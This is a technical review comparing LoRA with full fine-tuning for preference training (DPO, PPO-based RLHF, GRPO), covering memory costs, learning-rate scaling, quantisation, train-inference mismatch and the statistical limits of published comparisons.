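| Full DPO, separate reference model | 16 | 128 | 144 |
| Full DPO, reference log-probabilities stored in advance | 0 | 128 | 128 |
| LoRA DPO, rank 256, adapter-off reference | 16 | 11.2 | 27.2 |
| LoRA DPO, rank 16, separate reference model | 32 | 0.7 | 32.7 |
| LoRA DPO, rank 16, adapter-off reference | 16 | 0.7 | 16.7 |
| QLoRA DPO, rank 16, 4-bit base, adapter-off reference | 4 | 0.7 | 4.7 |

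Removing the separate reference model saves 16 GB either way, which is 11% of the total for full DPO but almost half for LoRA. A developer who keeps the reference model can shrink it, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* shows how to load one in 8-bit form. The 8-bit reference then differs slightly from the policy at the start, so the loss may not begin at exactly $\log 2$.

Software defaults can undo some of the memory saving. Hugging Face notes that TRL's DPO trainer loads a model in 32-bit precision if the user gives its name without a data type, which would double the memory for the frozen base to 32 GB.

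The estimates leave out activations, the intermediate results kept for the backward pass. LoRA stores nearly as many of these as full fine-tuning, since gradients still pass through every layer, and DPO stores them for two responses per example. The real memory ratio between full fine-tuning and LoRA is therefore smaller than in the table. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) reports measured peak memory for GRPO on Llama 3.1 8B. Full fine-tuning used a little over twice as much as LoRA at rank 256, whereas a count without activations would give a factor of about five.

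### Sharing one base among the models in PPO

RLHF with PPO needs more models than DPO, so it can gain more from sharing. It trains a policy and a value model, and it also runs a frozen reward model and a frozen reference model. If each has 8 billion parameters, all four can use a single frozen base:

| Model | Full fine-tuning (GB) | LoRA on a shared base, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 128 | base (16 GB) and a trained adapter (0.7 GB) |
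| Value model | 128 | trained adapter (0.7 GB) and a small output layer |
| Reward model | 16 | frozen adapter (0.1 GB) and a small output layer |
| Reference model | 16 | base with all adapters off, no extra memory |
| Total | 288 | about 17.5 GB |

This works only if all four models start from the same weights. The reward model has to be an adapter trained on the same base, which has to be the merged SFT model if RL starts from SFT. A reward model from another family or of another size needs its own base weights. TRL code hosted on Hugging Face has separate names for a policy adapter and a reward-model adapter on one pretrained model. Some implementations make the value model a single extra output layer on the policy, which saves an adapter but makes the two share most of their trained weights.

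Sharing saves memory but little computation, because each role still needs its own forward pass. GRPO with a verifier and no KL penalty needs only the policy, not the other three roles. The next section gives measured savings for PE-RLHF, a complete parameter-efficient RLHF pipeline.

### Learning rates

A developer who switches from full fine-tuning to LoRA usually has to raise the learning rate. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, for both SFT and RL. The main evidence is a sweep over 14 Llama and Qwen models, all trained on the Tülu 3 instruction data. They fitted the best rates with a formula of the form

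$$\text{learning rate} = C \cdot M \cdot \left(\frac{2000}{n}\right)^{p}$$

where $n$ is the length of the model's token vectors, $p$ depends on the model family, and $M$ is 1 for full fine-tuning. The best fit for LoRA was $M = 9.8$, with no sign that the ratio changes with the size of the model. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* warns that people often keep their old rate when they switch to LoRA and conclude that LoRA works poorly.

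Short runs seem to need a higher multiplier, around 15 for runs of fewer than about 100 steps, though Thinking Machines Lab call the evidence preliminary. While $B$ is near zero, changes to $A$ have almost no effect on the product $BA$. These changes have more effect as $B$ grows, so the effective learning rate rises during the run, and a short run ends before it has risen much.

Later measurements cast doubt on the exact figure. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) tested nine models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on four customer datasets. The best learning rate was $10^{-3}$ for LoRA at every size and near $3\times10^{-5}$ for full fine-tuning, a ratio of about 33. The rates they tried were roughly a factor of three apart, so they could hardly have distinguished a true ratio of 20 from one of 33. Some of their runs also had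 fewer than 100 steps. They advise reusing the LoRA rate instead of the ratio, because using $10^{-3}$ everywhere raised the loss by less than 0.01 compared with tuning the rate for each case. That applies to their cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually. A constant rate of $10^{-3}$ did worse in all six comparisons.

Nobody has a satisfactory theory of the tenfold ratio. Thinking Machines Lab tried to derive it by treating full-rank LoRA as equivalent to full fine-tuning, and got $n/2\alpha$. For $n = 4{,}096$ and $\alpha = 32$, this gives 64, well above the ratio they measured. The derived ratio also grows with model size, unlike the measured one.

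Chen and colleagues explain part of the pattern by analysing how large a learning rate can be before a layer's output changes too much in one step, in the limit of large $n$ and $r$. With the usual starting values ($A$ random, $B$ zero) and a scaling factor proportional to $1/r$, the best learning rate should fall as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for LoRA, regardless of rank, and as $1/n$ for full fine-tuning. The ratio of the LoRA rate to the full fine-tuning rate should then double when $n$ quadruples, which again conflicts with a constant ratio. The conflict may not be serious, because $n$ varies only about fivefold across common models, which changes the predicted ratio by a factor of 2.2.

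Chen and colleagues also find that with the opposite starting values ($B$ random, $A$ zero) and a scaling factor of 1, LoRA's best rate should depend on $n$ in the same way as full fine-tuning's. The two best rates were nearly equal in most of their experiments, including one with GRPO on Llama 3.1 8B. The tenfold rule therefore seems to result from LoRA's usual starting values and scaling factor, not from low rank itself. They note that their theory establishes only a necessary condition for the rates to match. It also assumes a simplified version of Adam and a single trainable layer.

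For DPO, Hugging Face sets the default learning rate to $10^{-6}$ and $\beta$ to 0.1, and suggests a learning rate of about $10^{-5}$ for adapters. Its guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines Lab results uses the same two learning rates for GRPO on a 3-billion-parameter model. The 14-model sweep used SFT, so applying the tenfold rule to DPO is an extrapolation. It is plausible because the ratio was also about ten in RL, but a developer comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning under DPO should still tune both rates.

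These learning rates are far lower than those for SFT. The developer has to choose a low rate to keep the steps small, because the small derivatives of the DPO loss don't do this under Adam. Multiplying every gradient by 0.05 would leave Adam's steps almost unchanged.

A poorly chosen learning rate can greatly reduce accuracy. In a test of LoRA on Llama 2 7B, *One Rate Is Not Enough* reports average accuracy of 77.6% near $2\times10^{-4}$, but 66.2% at $5\times10^{-5}$ and 61.1% at $5\times10^{-4}$. This 16.5-point spread is larger than most differences between training methods.

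### Quantised bases and merging

DPO can use a frozen base stored in 4 or 8 bits with no change to the loss. If the reference is the same quantised base with the adapter off, both models have the same rounding errors and the loss still starts at $\log 2$. Problems are more likely after training, when a developer merges the adapter.

A quantised matrix can hold only values on a coarse grid. Suppose a weight is 0.12 and the nearby grid points are 0.01 apart. An update of 0.003 gives 0.123, which rounds back to 0.12, so the update disappears. An update of 0.006 gives 0.126, which rounds to 0.13, so the weight changes by 0.01 instead. Tran and Yu (2026), in *EpiLoRA*, point out that merging into a quantised base changes only the entries whose update exceeds half a grid step, and can erase a small fine-tune. DPO and RL use low learning rates, so their updates may be especially easy to lose, depending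 on the length of the run.

For this reason, inference engines usually keep the adapter separate from a quantised base and run it at 16-bit precision, which slows the model down. Tran and Yu measured the slowdown for a rank-64 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model, using part of a recent NVIDIA Blackwell chip and one request at a time. The adapter made the model 16% slower with a 16-bit base, 26% slower with an 8-bit base and 43% slower with a 4-bit base. The percentage rises because the base gets faster while the adapter takes about as long in each case. Their software overlaps the two calculations and recovers much of the lost time.

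### When sampling and training disagree

Offline DPO and SFT calculate every probability with the training software. RL also has to generate responses, and it usually does so with a separate inference engine because the training software is too slow at generation. The two programs use different low-level routines and round numbers differently. Yao, Liu and colleagues found that the programs can assign very different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. For some tokens, one program gave a probability of 1 and the other gave 0.

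Let $\pi_\theta$ be the policy as the training software computes it, and $\mu$ the policy as the inference engine computes it. RL assumes that the responses come from $\pi_\theta$, but they come from $\mu$, which biases the gradient. Importance sampling corrects the bias by weighting each response by how much likelier it is under $\pi_\theta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\;\text{advantage}(y)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

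This ratio can become extreme over a whole response. If every token is 0.1% more likely under $\pi_\theta$, a response of 2,000 tokens has a ratio of 7.4. Developers therefore often apply the ratio to each token separately and cap it. A token with a probability of 0.30 in training and 0.10 in sampling has a ratio of 3, which a cap of 2 reduces to 2. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) limits the ratio to between 0 and 4 and uses LoRA with rank 32, a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ for most runs and no KL penalty.

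Capping may not be enough for long runs. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that it stabilises training, even with a heavily quantised sampler, but Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, found that it only delayed collapse. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model using LoRA at rank 32, capped ratios and the usual 16-bit format, BF16, training collapsed after about 600 steps. It stayed stable with FP16, another 16-bit format, which covers a smaller range of numbers but stores each one more precisely. The next number above 1 is 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16. Full fine-tuning with BF16 also collapsed in their tests, so LoRA is not the cause.

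LoRA does affect the problem in other ways. Because only the adapter changes, the trainer can send just the adapter to the inference engine after each update. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes an RL training system that does this and also lets the engine use an 8-bit copy of the base model while the adapter trains at 16-bit precision. With full fine-tuning, the engine would have to quantise all the weights again after every update. But using an 8-bit engine with a 16-bit trainer increases the difference between their token probabilities.

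Tran and Yu measured the mismatch between the engine and the trainer when training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with LoRA and GRPO. When the engine used 8-bit weights and the trainer used 16-bit weights, the KL divergence between them was 12 to 21 times as large as when both used 16-bit weights. Training on the engine's own 8-bit weights removed this part of the mismatch. Most of the remaining mismatch came from the engine also rounding its intermediate results to 8 bits, and disappeared when the engine stopped rounding them.

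The mismatch lowered the final model's accuracy. RL at 16 bits raised accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks from 50.5% to about 60%. Runs with an 8-bit engine and no correction ended 4.9 points lower, losing about half of the gain. Runs with capped ratios, or with an engine that matched the trainer's arithmetic, ended within 0.6 points of the 16-bit result. These runs lasted 200 steps, well short of the point where Qi and colleagues' LoRA run collapsed, so they don't show whether capping is enough for longer training.

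Using the same 8-bit weights for sampling and training also saves memory. Tran and Yu were able to train a 27-billion-parameter model this way on a single 48 GB chip, which is too small to hold even the model's 16-bit weights. The model reached 60.8%, compared with 61.7% for 16-bit training on two larger chips.

Online DPO also samples responses, but it is probably less sensitive to the mismatch, because the training software computes all four log-probabilities and the loss doesn't assume that the responses came from exactly the current policy. The mismatch still changes which responses enter the pairs. It also matters for any model that developers fine-tune with one program and deploy with another, because users get $\mu$ rather than the $\pi_\theta$ that training improved.

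## Does LoRA match full fine-tuning when the objective is human preference?

In published comparisons, LoRA performs about as well as full fine-tuning on preference objectives, but there are few direct comparisons, and most have flaws that could hide a real difference or create a false one. The most carefully tuned LoRA experiments used SFT, or RL with answers that a program checks, so they don't show whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning on preferences.

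### RLHF with LoRA

Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues at Google made the broadest comparison in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). They ran RLHF on six datasets with full fine-tuning and with LoRA. The LoRA version, which they call PE-RLHF, used adapters for the reward model, the policy and the value model. They present their work as the first to show that LoRA can match standard RLHF, although Sun and colleagues had compared a LoRA-trained RLHF model with a fully fine-tuned one in 2023.

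The text experiments used three sizes of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, labelled XXS, XS and S. The paper doesn't give their parameter counts. For each dataset, every policy trained against the same reward model, so differences in the results come from how the policy was trained. A larger model, PaLM 2 L, judged the responses. It compared each summary with a baseline summary, and a win counted only if the judge preferred the policy's summary in both orders of presentation. For harmlessness, it gave each response a yes or no.

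The table gives the results for PaLM 2 S in percent. The reward models for the first four tasks were trained on human preferences, and the one for phone control on human demonstrations.

| Task | SFT only | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies | 75.5 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 98.2 |
| Helpful answers | 50.0 | 63.0 | 61.3 | 57.9 |
| Reddit summaries | 50.0 | 87.0 | 86.5 | 85.0 |
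| Message summaries | 50.0 | 73.2 | 75.5 | 73.1 |
| Phone control | 77.7 | 81.6 | 86.4 | 77.7 |

In the paper's main comparison, LoRA scored 98.2% on harmlessness and full fine-tuning 96.6%. On helpfulness, LoRA scored 61.3% and full fine-tuning 63.0%. LoRA's harmlessness figure comes from rank 1 and its helpfulness figure from rank 16. Picking the best of four ranks for each task gives LoRA four chances to score well by luck. At rank 16 throughout, LoRA was behind on three tasks, by at most 1.7 points, and ahead on two.

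The gap in helpfulness looks larger as a share of the gain from RL. Full fine-tuning gained 13 points over SFT and LoRA gained 11.3, or 87% as much. On Reddit summaries, LoRA achieved 99% of the gain. It did worst relative to full fine-tuning on questions about images, with Gemini Pro as the model. Full fine-tuning raised accuracy there by 5.5 points over SFT, while the best LoRA run, at rank 32, raised it by 3.9.

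Sidahmed and colleagues contradict themselves on whether rank matters for the policy. They say in the text that higher ranks produce better policies, but in a table caption they report no significant variation. The effect of rank differed by task. In phone control, the score rose steadily from 77.7% at rank 1, no better than SFT, to 86.4% at rank 16. Helpfulness also rose overall, though rank 4 scored higher than rank 8, and harmlessness was highest at rank 1.

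LoRA rank made little difference to the reward models' pairwise accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the model scores the preferred response higher. No rank was consistently best. At rank 4, LoRA reached 78.7% on harmlessness, 82.2% on helpfulness and 79.7% on Reddit summaries, compared with 76.6%, 83.2% and 78.7% for full fine-tuning.

### Model size and tuning in PE-RLHF

Sidahmed and colleagues conclude that LoRA gets closer to full fine-tuning as the model grows. For policies, this conclusion depends heavily on the smallest model's result on Reddit summaries, where it won 31.7% of comparisons with LoRA and 48.4% with full fine-tuning. On the other four text tasks, the two methods were within three points of each other at that size. At the middle size, LoRA was ahead on four of the five tasks, so its relative performance did not improve steadily with scale.

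Some of the large differences seem to come from failed runs. In phone control, the smallest model scored 24.3% after SFT, 14.6% after RL with LoRA and 11.7% after RL with full fine-tuning, so RL made it worse either way. The middle-sized model scored 69.4% with LoRA and 52.4% with full fine-tuning. This 17-point gap is more likely to come from poor settings for the full run than from the ability to change every weight.

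The learning rates support this suspicion. For the reward models, the researchers tried several rates with each method. The best rate for harmlessness was $2\times10^{-4}$ with LoRA and $10^{-5}$ with full fine-tuning, and for Reddit summaries it was $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-5}$. LoRA's best rate was therefore 20 times higher on the first task and 10 times higher on the second, in line with the roughly tenfold rule from SFT. For the policies, however, the paper gives only one rate per dataset, $10^{-5}$ for Reddit summaries and $10^{-4}$ for message summaries. If LoRA and full fine-tuning shared these rates, the low one probably favoured full fine-tuning on Reddit and the high one LoRA on messages. The PaLM 2 S results fit this pattern, but LoRA won on both datasets with the middle-sized model, so the rates can't explain everything.

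Applying the adapters only to the attention matrices may also have held LoRA back, since that placement did worse in Thinking Machines Lab's later tests. A repeat with adapters on every matrix might well favour LoRA more.

The measured savings were useful but much smaller than you would expect from counting weights. Training a reward model with LoRA took 43 to 74% of the peak memory of full fine-tuning and ran 1.15 to 1.9 times as fast. Training a policy with LoRA took 74 to 80% of the memory and ran 1.05 to 1.3 times as fast. The earlier estimate of a much larger memory saving assumed that all four models shared one base, and it left out activations and the memory needed to generate responses. Speed improved less in the RL stage because each step also included sampling responses, scoring them and running the reference model, none of which LoRA speeds up.

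### DPO and its variants

*Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025) gives the widest comparison across preference losses. It trained three models with five losses, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning for each, on pairs of replies in which one follows a better emotional support strategy than the other. The score measures how accurately a model chooses a strategy, and most of the models scored between 20 and 40. The table shows LoRA's score minus that of full fine-tuning.

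| Loss | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +1.40 | −5.62 | +0.16 |
| SimPO | +4.31 | +2.40 | +8.28 |
| IPO | −2.48 | −2.39 | +2.14 |
| KTO | +0.20 | −2.65 | −3.84 |
| ORPO | +1.04 | +0.29 | −2.45 |
| *LoRA updates per full fine-tuning update* | 1 | 1/12 | 12 |

LoRA was ahead in nine of the fifteen comparisons, and the average difference was 0.05 points. This is weak evidence of parity because the two methods were trained unequally, as the last row shows. For Qwen, full fine-tuning ran for three epochs (passes through the data) with 32 examples per update, while LoRA ran for one epoch with 128, so LoRA made one-twelfth as many updates. For Gemma, LoRA made twelve times as many updates as full fine-tuning.

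LoRA's results on a second version of the score, which weights the strategies differently, closely follow this imbalance. LoRA lost all five comparisons for Qwen, by 5.9 points on average, and was ahead by 2.8 points on average for Gemma. For Llama, which had equal numbers of updates, LoRA won all five comparisons, by 3.0 points on average.

Even for Llama, the objective differed between full fine-tuning and LoRA. In DPO, $\beta$ was 0.7 for full fine-tuning and 0.01 for LoRA. A $\beta$ seventy times smaller lets the policy move much further from the reference model before the loss flattens out. SimPO's $\beta$ and target margin also differed, so LoRA's lead on all three models with that loss doesn't show that LoRA and SimPO suit each other. The results show that LoRA can produce a competitive model with any of the five losses, but they don't isolate LoRA's effect, because the study adjusted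 these settings for each case.

Oi and colleagues, who proposed the autoregressive version of DPO, provide a comparison across ranks. They trained Llama 3 8B on solutions to GSM8K problems and measured its accuracy:

| Loss | LoRA, rank 4 | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 64 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.53 | 64.37 | 63.84 | 64.37 |
| Autoregressive DPO | 65.81 | 68.08 | 68.23 | 67.32 |

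For ordinary DPO, rank hardly mattered. The full fine-tuning result needs caution because it matches the rank-16 result to two decimal places, and both scored 18.00 on Math500. This could be coincidence, but a copying error seems more likely.

Three other losses give usable comparisons: autoregressive DPO, a version of DPO that gives extra weight to the tokens most responsible for a wrong answer, and a combination of the two. Rank-16 LoRA beat full fine-tuning on GSM8K with all three, by 0.4 to 1.7 points. The standard deviation over three LoRA runs was below 0.2 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the larger gaps, but the learning rate might. The paper gives $2\times10^{-5}$ or $4\times10^{-5}$ for its LoRA runs and no separate rate for full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning used the same rates, its learning rate was at least 20 times Hugging Face's default for DPO.

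Autoregressive DPO gained 2.4 points between ranks 4 and 64, while ordinary DPO gained 0.3. A loss that provides feedback at many points in a response might make use of more trainable parameters than one that provides it once per response, but one model and one learning rate are too little evidence to establish this. The task also did not involve human preferences, since solutions were preferred for having the correct answer. Oi and colleagues also trained on chat preferences, but did not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning there.

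Feng and Yang also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning under DPO, but DPO added little to SFT on their small model, so a difference between the two methods would have been hard to detect.

The largest open model these studies trained with both LoRA and full fine-tuning is Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters. Oi and colleagues report 88.10% for DPO and 89.23% for their own loss on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but give no full fine-tuning result at that size. The PaLM 2 results suggest that LoRA does relatively better on larger models, but this remains untested at 30 billion parameters and above, where the memory savings matter most.

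### SFT and DPO with small adapters

When DPO with LoRA produces a poor model, the cause may be something other than the adapter. In *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques*, Thakkar and colleagues (2024) ran more than 300 experiments with LoRA and QLoRA. They varied the dataset, the objective (SFT or DPO) and the starting model, and used five random seeds. The four starting models, each with 7 billion parameters, were two pretrained base models and their instruction-tuned versions.

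These are the win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, in percent, after LoRA training on the helpfulness part of a dataset called BeaverTails:

| Starting model | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1 (base) | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Mistral 7B (base) | 8.9 | 6.0 |
| Vicuna 1.3 (instruction-tuned) | 12.4 | 20.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 12.3 | 19.0 |

SFT worked better on the base models and DPO on the instruction-tuned ones, and the same was true when training on the harmlessness part of the data. DPO could also seriously damage a base model. After DPO on the helpfulness data, Mistral 7B scored −9.4 on a toxicity test where higher is better, compared with 1.3 after SFT.

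Thakkar and colleagues suggest that a base model is too weak to act as its own reward model, as DPO requires. A simpler explanation is that a base model has not learned to answer questions. SFT teaches this directly, while DPO only widens the gap in likelihood between two responses and can make both less likely. The pattern also depends on the data. On the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic, DPO with QLoRA beat SFT even on the base models, though all the win rates were below 4%.

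The study had no full fine-tuning runs, so it can't show whether LoRA made any of these failures worse. Its comparison of objectives is also confounded, because SFT and DPO used different adapter settings. After a search for good settings, the researchers used rank 64 on two attention matrices for SFT, and rank 16 on all seven attention and MLP matrices for DPO. For LLaMA 1, that is about 34 million trained parameters for SFT and 40 million for DPO. The totals are similar, but SFT had the weaker, attention-only placement, so some of DPO's advantage on instruction-tuned models may come from adapter placement.

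Thakkar and colleagues also report that QLoRA and LoRA performed similarly. Their results support this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, where the two were always within 1.5 points of each other after training on BeaverTails. On AlpacaEval, LoRA did better in 14 of 16 comparisons. The largest gap was for Vicuna trained with DPO on the helpfulness data, where the win rate was 20.4% with LoRA and 11.9% with QLoRA. The choice of parameterisation can therefore have little effect on a knowledge test and still affect the open-ended answers that preference training is meant to improve.

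### Rewards from a language model judge

In a more recent experiment, LoRA seemed to fall behind full fine-tuning. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the 4-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3 to answer medical questions. Another language model scored each answer against a list of criteria, and GRPO used the score as its reward. The reward stands in for human judgement but doesn't come from human preference pairs.

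Liu and colleagues tested three rewards: scores from GPT-4o-mini, scores from DeepSeek V3.1, and a combination of two judges that ignored answers on which the judges strongly disagreed. On 1,000 questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the model scored 0.266 before this training. Full fine-tuning raised the score to 0.296, 0.317 and 0.330 with the three rewards, in that order. LoRA at rank 32 reached 0.295 with each of them. Liu and colleagues conclude that the adapter's capacity, not the quality of the reward, probably limited LoRA's score.

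A learning rate that was too low is at least as plausible an explanation. The adapters covered attention and the MLP, which gave them tens of millions of trainable parameters, while a training run had only 100 steps and 6,400 scored answers. Liu and colleagues say that all runs shared the same GRPO settings. A learning rate that suits full fine-tuning would be about ten times too low for LoRA, and perhaps further off in such a short run. Answer lengths also suggest that training barely changed the LoRA model. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, its answers averaged 1,629 characters, compared with 1,610 for the untrained model and 3,869 for the fully fine-tuned one.

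The apparent tie with GPT-4o-mini as judge, 0.295 against 0.296, is also misleading because the test cut answers off at 1,024 tokens. The fully fine-tuned model reached the recorded length limit in 43% of its answers, compared with 1.4% for the LoRA model. When answers could run to 8,192 tokens, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.339 on the larger set of English questions. There is no such result for LoRA, but its score would probably have changed little because so few of its answers were cut off, so the real gap may be around four points.

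Judges are known to favour longer answers, which are not necessarily better. Liu and colleagues found that a length penalty kept the fully fine-tuned model's answers to 1,815 characters and raised its score on the shorter test to 0.314. So LoRA's answers did not score lower simply because they were short.

### How much a tie can show

A judge that makes mistakes makes two models look more alike. Suppose a policy truly deserves to win a fraction $p$ of comparisons, and the judge gives the wrong verdict with probability $e$, whichever response is better. The observed win rate is then

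$$p_{\text{obs}} = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

With a judge error rate of $e = 0.2$, true win rates of 60% and 55% appear as 56% and 53%, so a gap of 5 points shrinks to 3. Sidahmed and colleagues found that their judge agreed with people on 77.2% of summaries and 90.7% of harmlessness ratings. They checked only 50 examples, so the summary figure is uncertain by about 12 points either way.

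Random errors at a rate of 0.2 would also cap every win rate at 80%, yet the fully fine-tuned policy won 87% of comparisons on Reddit summaries. Either the check understated the judge's accuracy or the judge's errors were not random. Systematic errors are a bigger problem, because they can favour one model over another. Liu and colleagues had two judges grade the same saved answers from two fully fine-tuned models. GPT-4o-mini scored the models at 33.9% and 33.8%, but GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from a different company, scored them at 30.8% and 33.2%. The model that dropped to 30.8% had been trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores. Changing the judge widened the gap between the models from 0.1 to 2.4 points, which is larger than most of the differences between LoRA and full fine-tuning in PE-RLHF.

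The message-summary dataset in PE-RLHF has 500 test examples, which also limits precision. If the two win rates are treated as independent, the 95% interval for LoRA's 2.3-point lead runs from about −3 to +8 points. The interval would be wider if it included variation between training runs.

When the interval for the difference between two models' scores includes zero, the experiment hasn't shown which model is better, but it hasn't shown that they are equally good either. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2025), which applied DPO with LoRA to different blocks of layers, makes this distinction. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, 27 of its 28 comparisons had intervals that included zero. It also warns that AlpacaEval's length correction can return a win rate of exactly 50.00 for two similar models, and that this doesn't prove they are equivalent.

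The same study supports a more useful claim, which is a limit on how much quality the smaller adapter could have lost. Adapting a selected block of layers in Qwen 2.5 7B raised its score on a five-point quality scale by 0.152 points over the untrained model. The selected block scored 0.020 lower than adapting all the layers, with an interval from −0.073 to +0.031. One can therefore be reasonably confident that the smaller adapter lost no more than about half of the gain. Whether that is good enough depends on how much loss a developer would accept, and none of the comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning above set such a limit in advance.

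Early claims of parity with full fine-tuning in supervised learning weakened under closer testing, which is a reason for caution about preference objectives too. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a 2022 re-examination which found that earlier researchers often used the same data to choose a checkpoint and to report its score, and rarely tested for significance. With separate data for those two steps and 10 to 20 random seeds, LoRA was 0.7 to 1.9 points behind full fine-tuning on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

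O'Neill and colleagues found a similarly small but consistent gap in SFT. In 72 comparisons with the same model, data and batch size, full fine-tuning always had a validation loss at least as low as LoRA's, though LoRA typically achieved 98% of the improvement. Validation loss is precise enough to reveal a gap this small. On Reddit summaries, where full RLHF gained 37 points over SFT, a 2% shortfall would be 0.7 points, too small to detect reliably with the judge used in PE-RLHF. LoRA could have a disadvantage of that size on every preference task without any of these studies detecting it, although people might not notice the difference either.

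## Does the objective decide how many trainable parameters are needed?

The number of trainable parameters needed does seem to depend on the objective. In experiments on mathematics, RL with checkable answers has worked with far fewer trained parameters than SFT, in one case with only 13. The leading explanation is that a reward carries much less information than an example response, so an adapter needs less capacity to store what the model learns. This explanation fits many of the results, but two groups of researchers have reported exceptions, and nobody seems to have tested DPO with very small adapters.

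### How many bits a response provides

Thinking Machines Lab compare the objectives by how many bits of information each gives the model. In SFT, a token in an example response provides more information the lower the probability the model assigned to it. The total log loss over the first pass through a dataset, in bits, is an upper limit on the information needed to memorise the dataset. For language models, this loss is usually about 1 bit per token, so a 1,000-token example supplies up to about 1,000 bits. In RL with a verifier, the model generates the 1,000 tokens itself, and the reward is the only new information from outside.

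To make this precise, let $F$ be the reward function, which the model has to learn about by trial. After one response $y$, the simplest policy-gradient update is

$$g = S \cdot \text{Adv}, \qquad S = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where Adv is the advantage. The policy sampled $y$ without access to $F$. Given everything that happened earlier in training, $S$ therefore contains no information about $F$. Write $I(X;F)$ for the number of bits that $X$ reveals about $F$, and $H(X)$ for the average number of bits needed to record $X$. Then, given the training history,

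$$I(g;F) \;\le\; I\big((S,\text{Adv});F\big) \;=\; I(\text{Adv};F \mid S) \;\le\; H(\text{Adv})$$

The first step uses the data-processing inequality, which means that a calculation can't add information to its inputs. The second step holds because $S$ contains no information about $F$, and the third because a quantity can't provide more bits of information than it contains.

A reward of 0 or 1 supplies at most 1 bit of information per response, and reaches that limit only when success and failure are equally likely. The average is 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%, and a model that never succeeds learns nothing from the reward. The limit grows slowly as the reward becomes more detailed, so a reward model with 256 distinguishable scores would still supply at most 8 bits per response, regardless of length.

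In one experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 responses to each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 LoRA on Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters. Earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter after long training, so even this smallest LoRA could hold roughly 6 million bits. SFT on 10,000 responses of 1,000 tokens each would supply up to 10 million bits, more than this LoRA could store.

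DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained in a much larger run, on about 5.3 million responses. By the same count, those responses supplied at most 5.3 million bits of information. DeepSeek updated every weight, but Thinking Machines Lab predict on that basis that LoRA could reproduce the result.

The argument is incomplete, because a small adapter with room to store the information may still be unable to reach a good policy. One bit is enough to specify that a model should answer in French, but a model that can't already produce French would need large changes to do so. The argument is therefore more convincing when the model already has the ability that the reward selects for. Thinking Machines Lab also limit the argument to policy-gradient methods, since an RL algorithm that learned to predict its environment could extract much more information from each episode.

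*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) gives a second reason to expect a difference. An example response mixes what matters for the task with irrelevant details, such as the writer's choice of words. The SFT loss doesn't separate the two, so the model has to use capacity on both. In RL, features that help the model succeed correlate with high rewards, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel out over repeated samples from the policy.

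### Rank under SFT and RL

Thinking Machines Lab tested LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and tuned the learning rate separately for each condition. For SFT, they measured log loss over one pass through the Tülu 3 instruction data and one through part of OpenThoughts3, a reasoning dataset. With full fine-tuning and high-rank LoRA, the loss fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Low-rank adapters followed the same line at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks, though they kept learning at a slower rate.

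Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, found a similar limit when training a model to write clinical notes. Ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while rank 8 and above kept up. Each example had about 1,000 output tokens, so at 1 bit per token the data held about 30 million bits. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, rank 4 can store about 22 million bits and rank 8 about 44 million, which would also put the limit between ranks 4 and 8. The agreement may be partly luck, since clinical notes could well carry less than 1 bit per token.

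For RL, Thinking Machines Lab trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and MATH. They avoided Qwen models here because Qwen's pretraining data included material that improves mathematical performance, which makes it harder to tell what RL itself teaches. LoRA with rank 1 matched the peak accuracy of full fine-tuning to within the noise of RL, and LoRA worked well over a wider range of learning rates than full fine-tuning did.

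A larger test used Qwen3 8B and DeepMath, a dataset of about 103,000 harder problems. At the best learning rate for each setting, the learning curves for different LoRA ranks and for full fine-tuning were almost identical. Scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, were similar too. The LoRA models also learned to write longer reasoning and to go back and check their work, as the fully fine-tuned model did.

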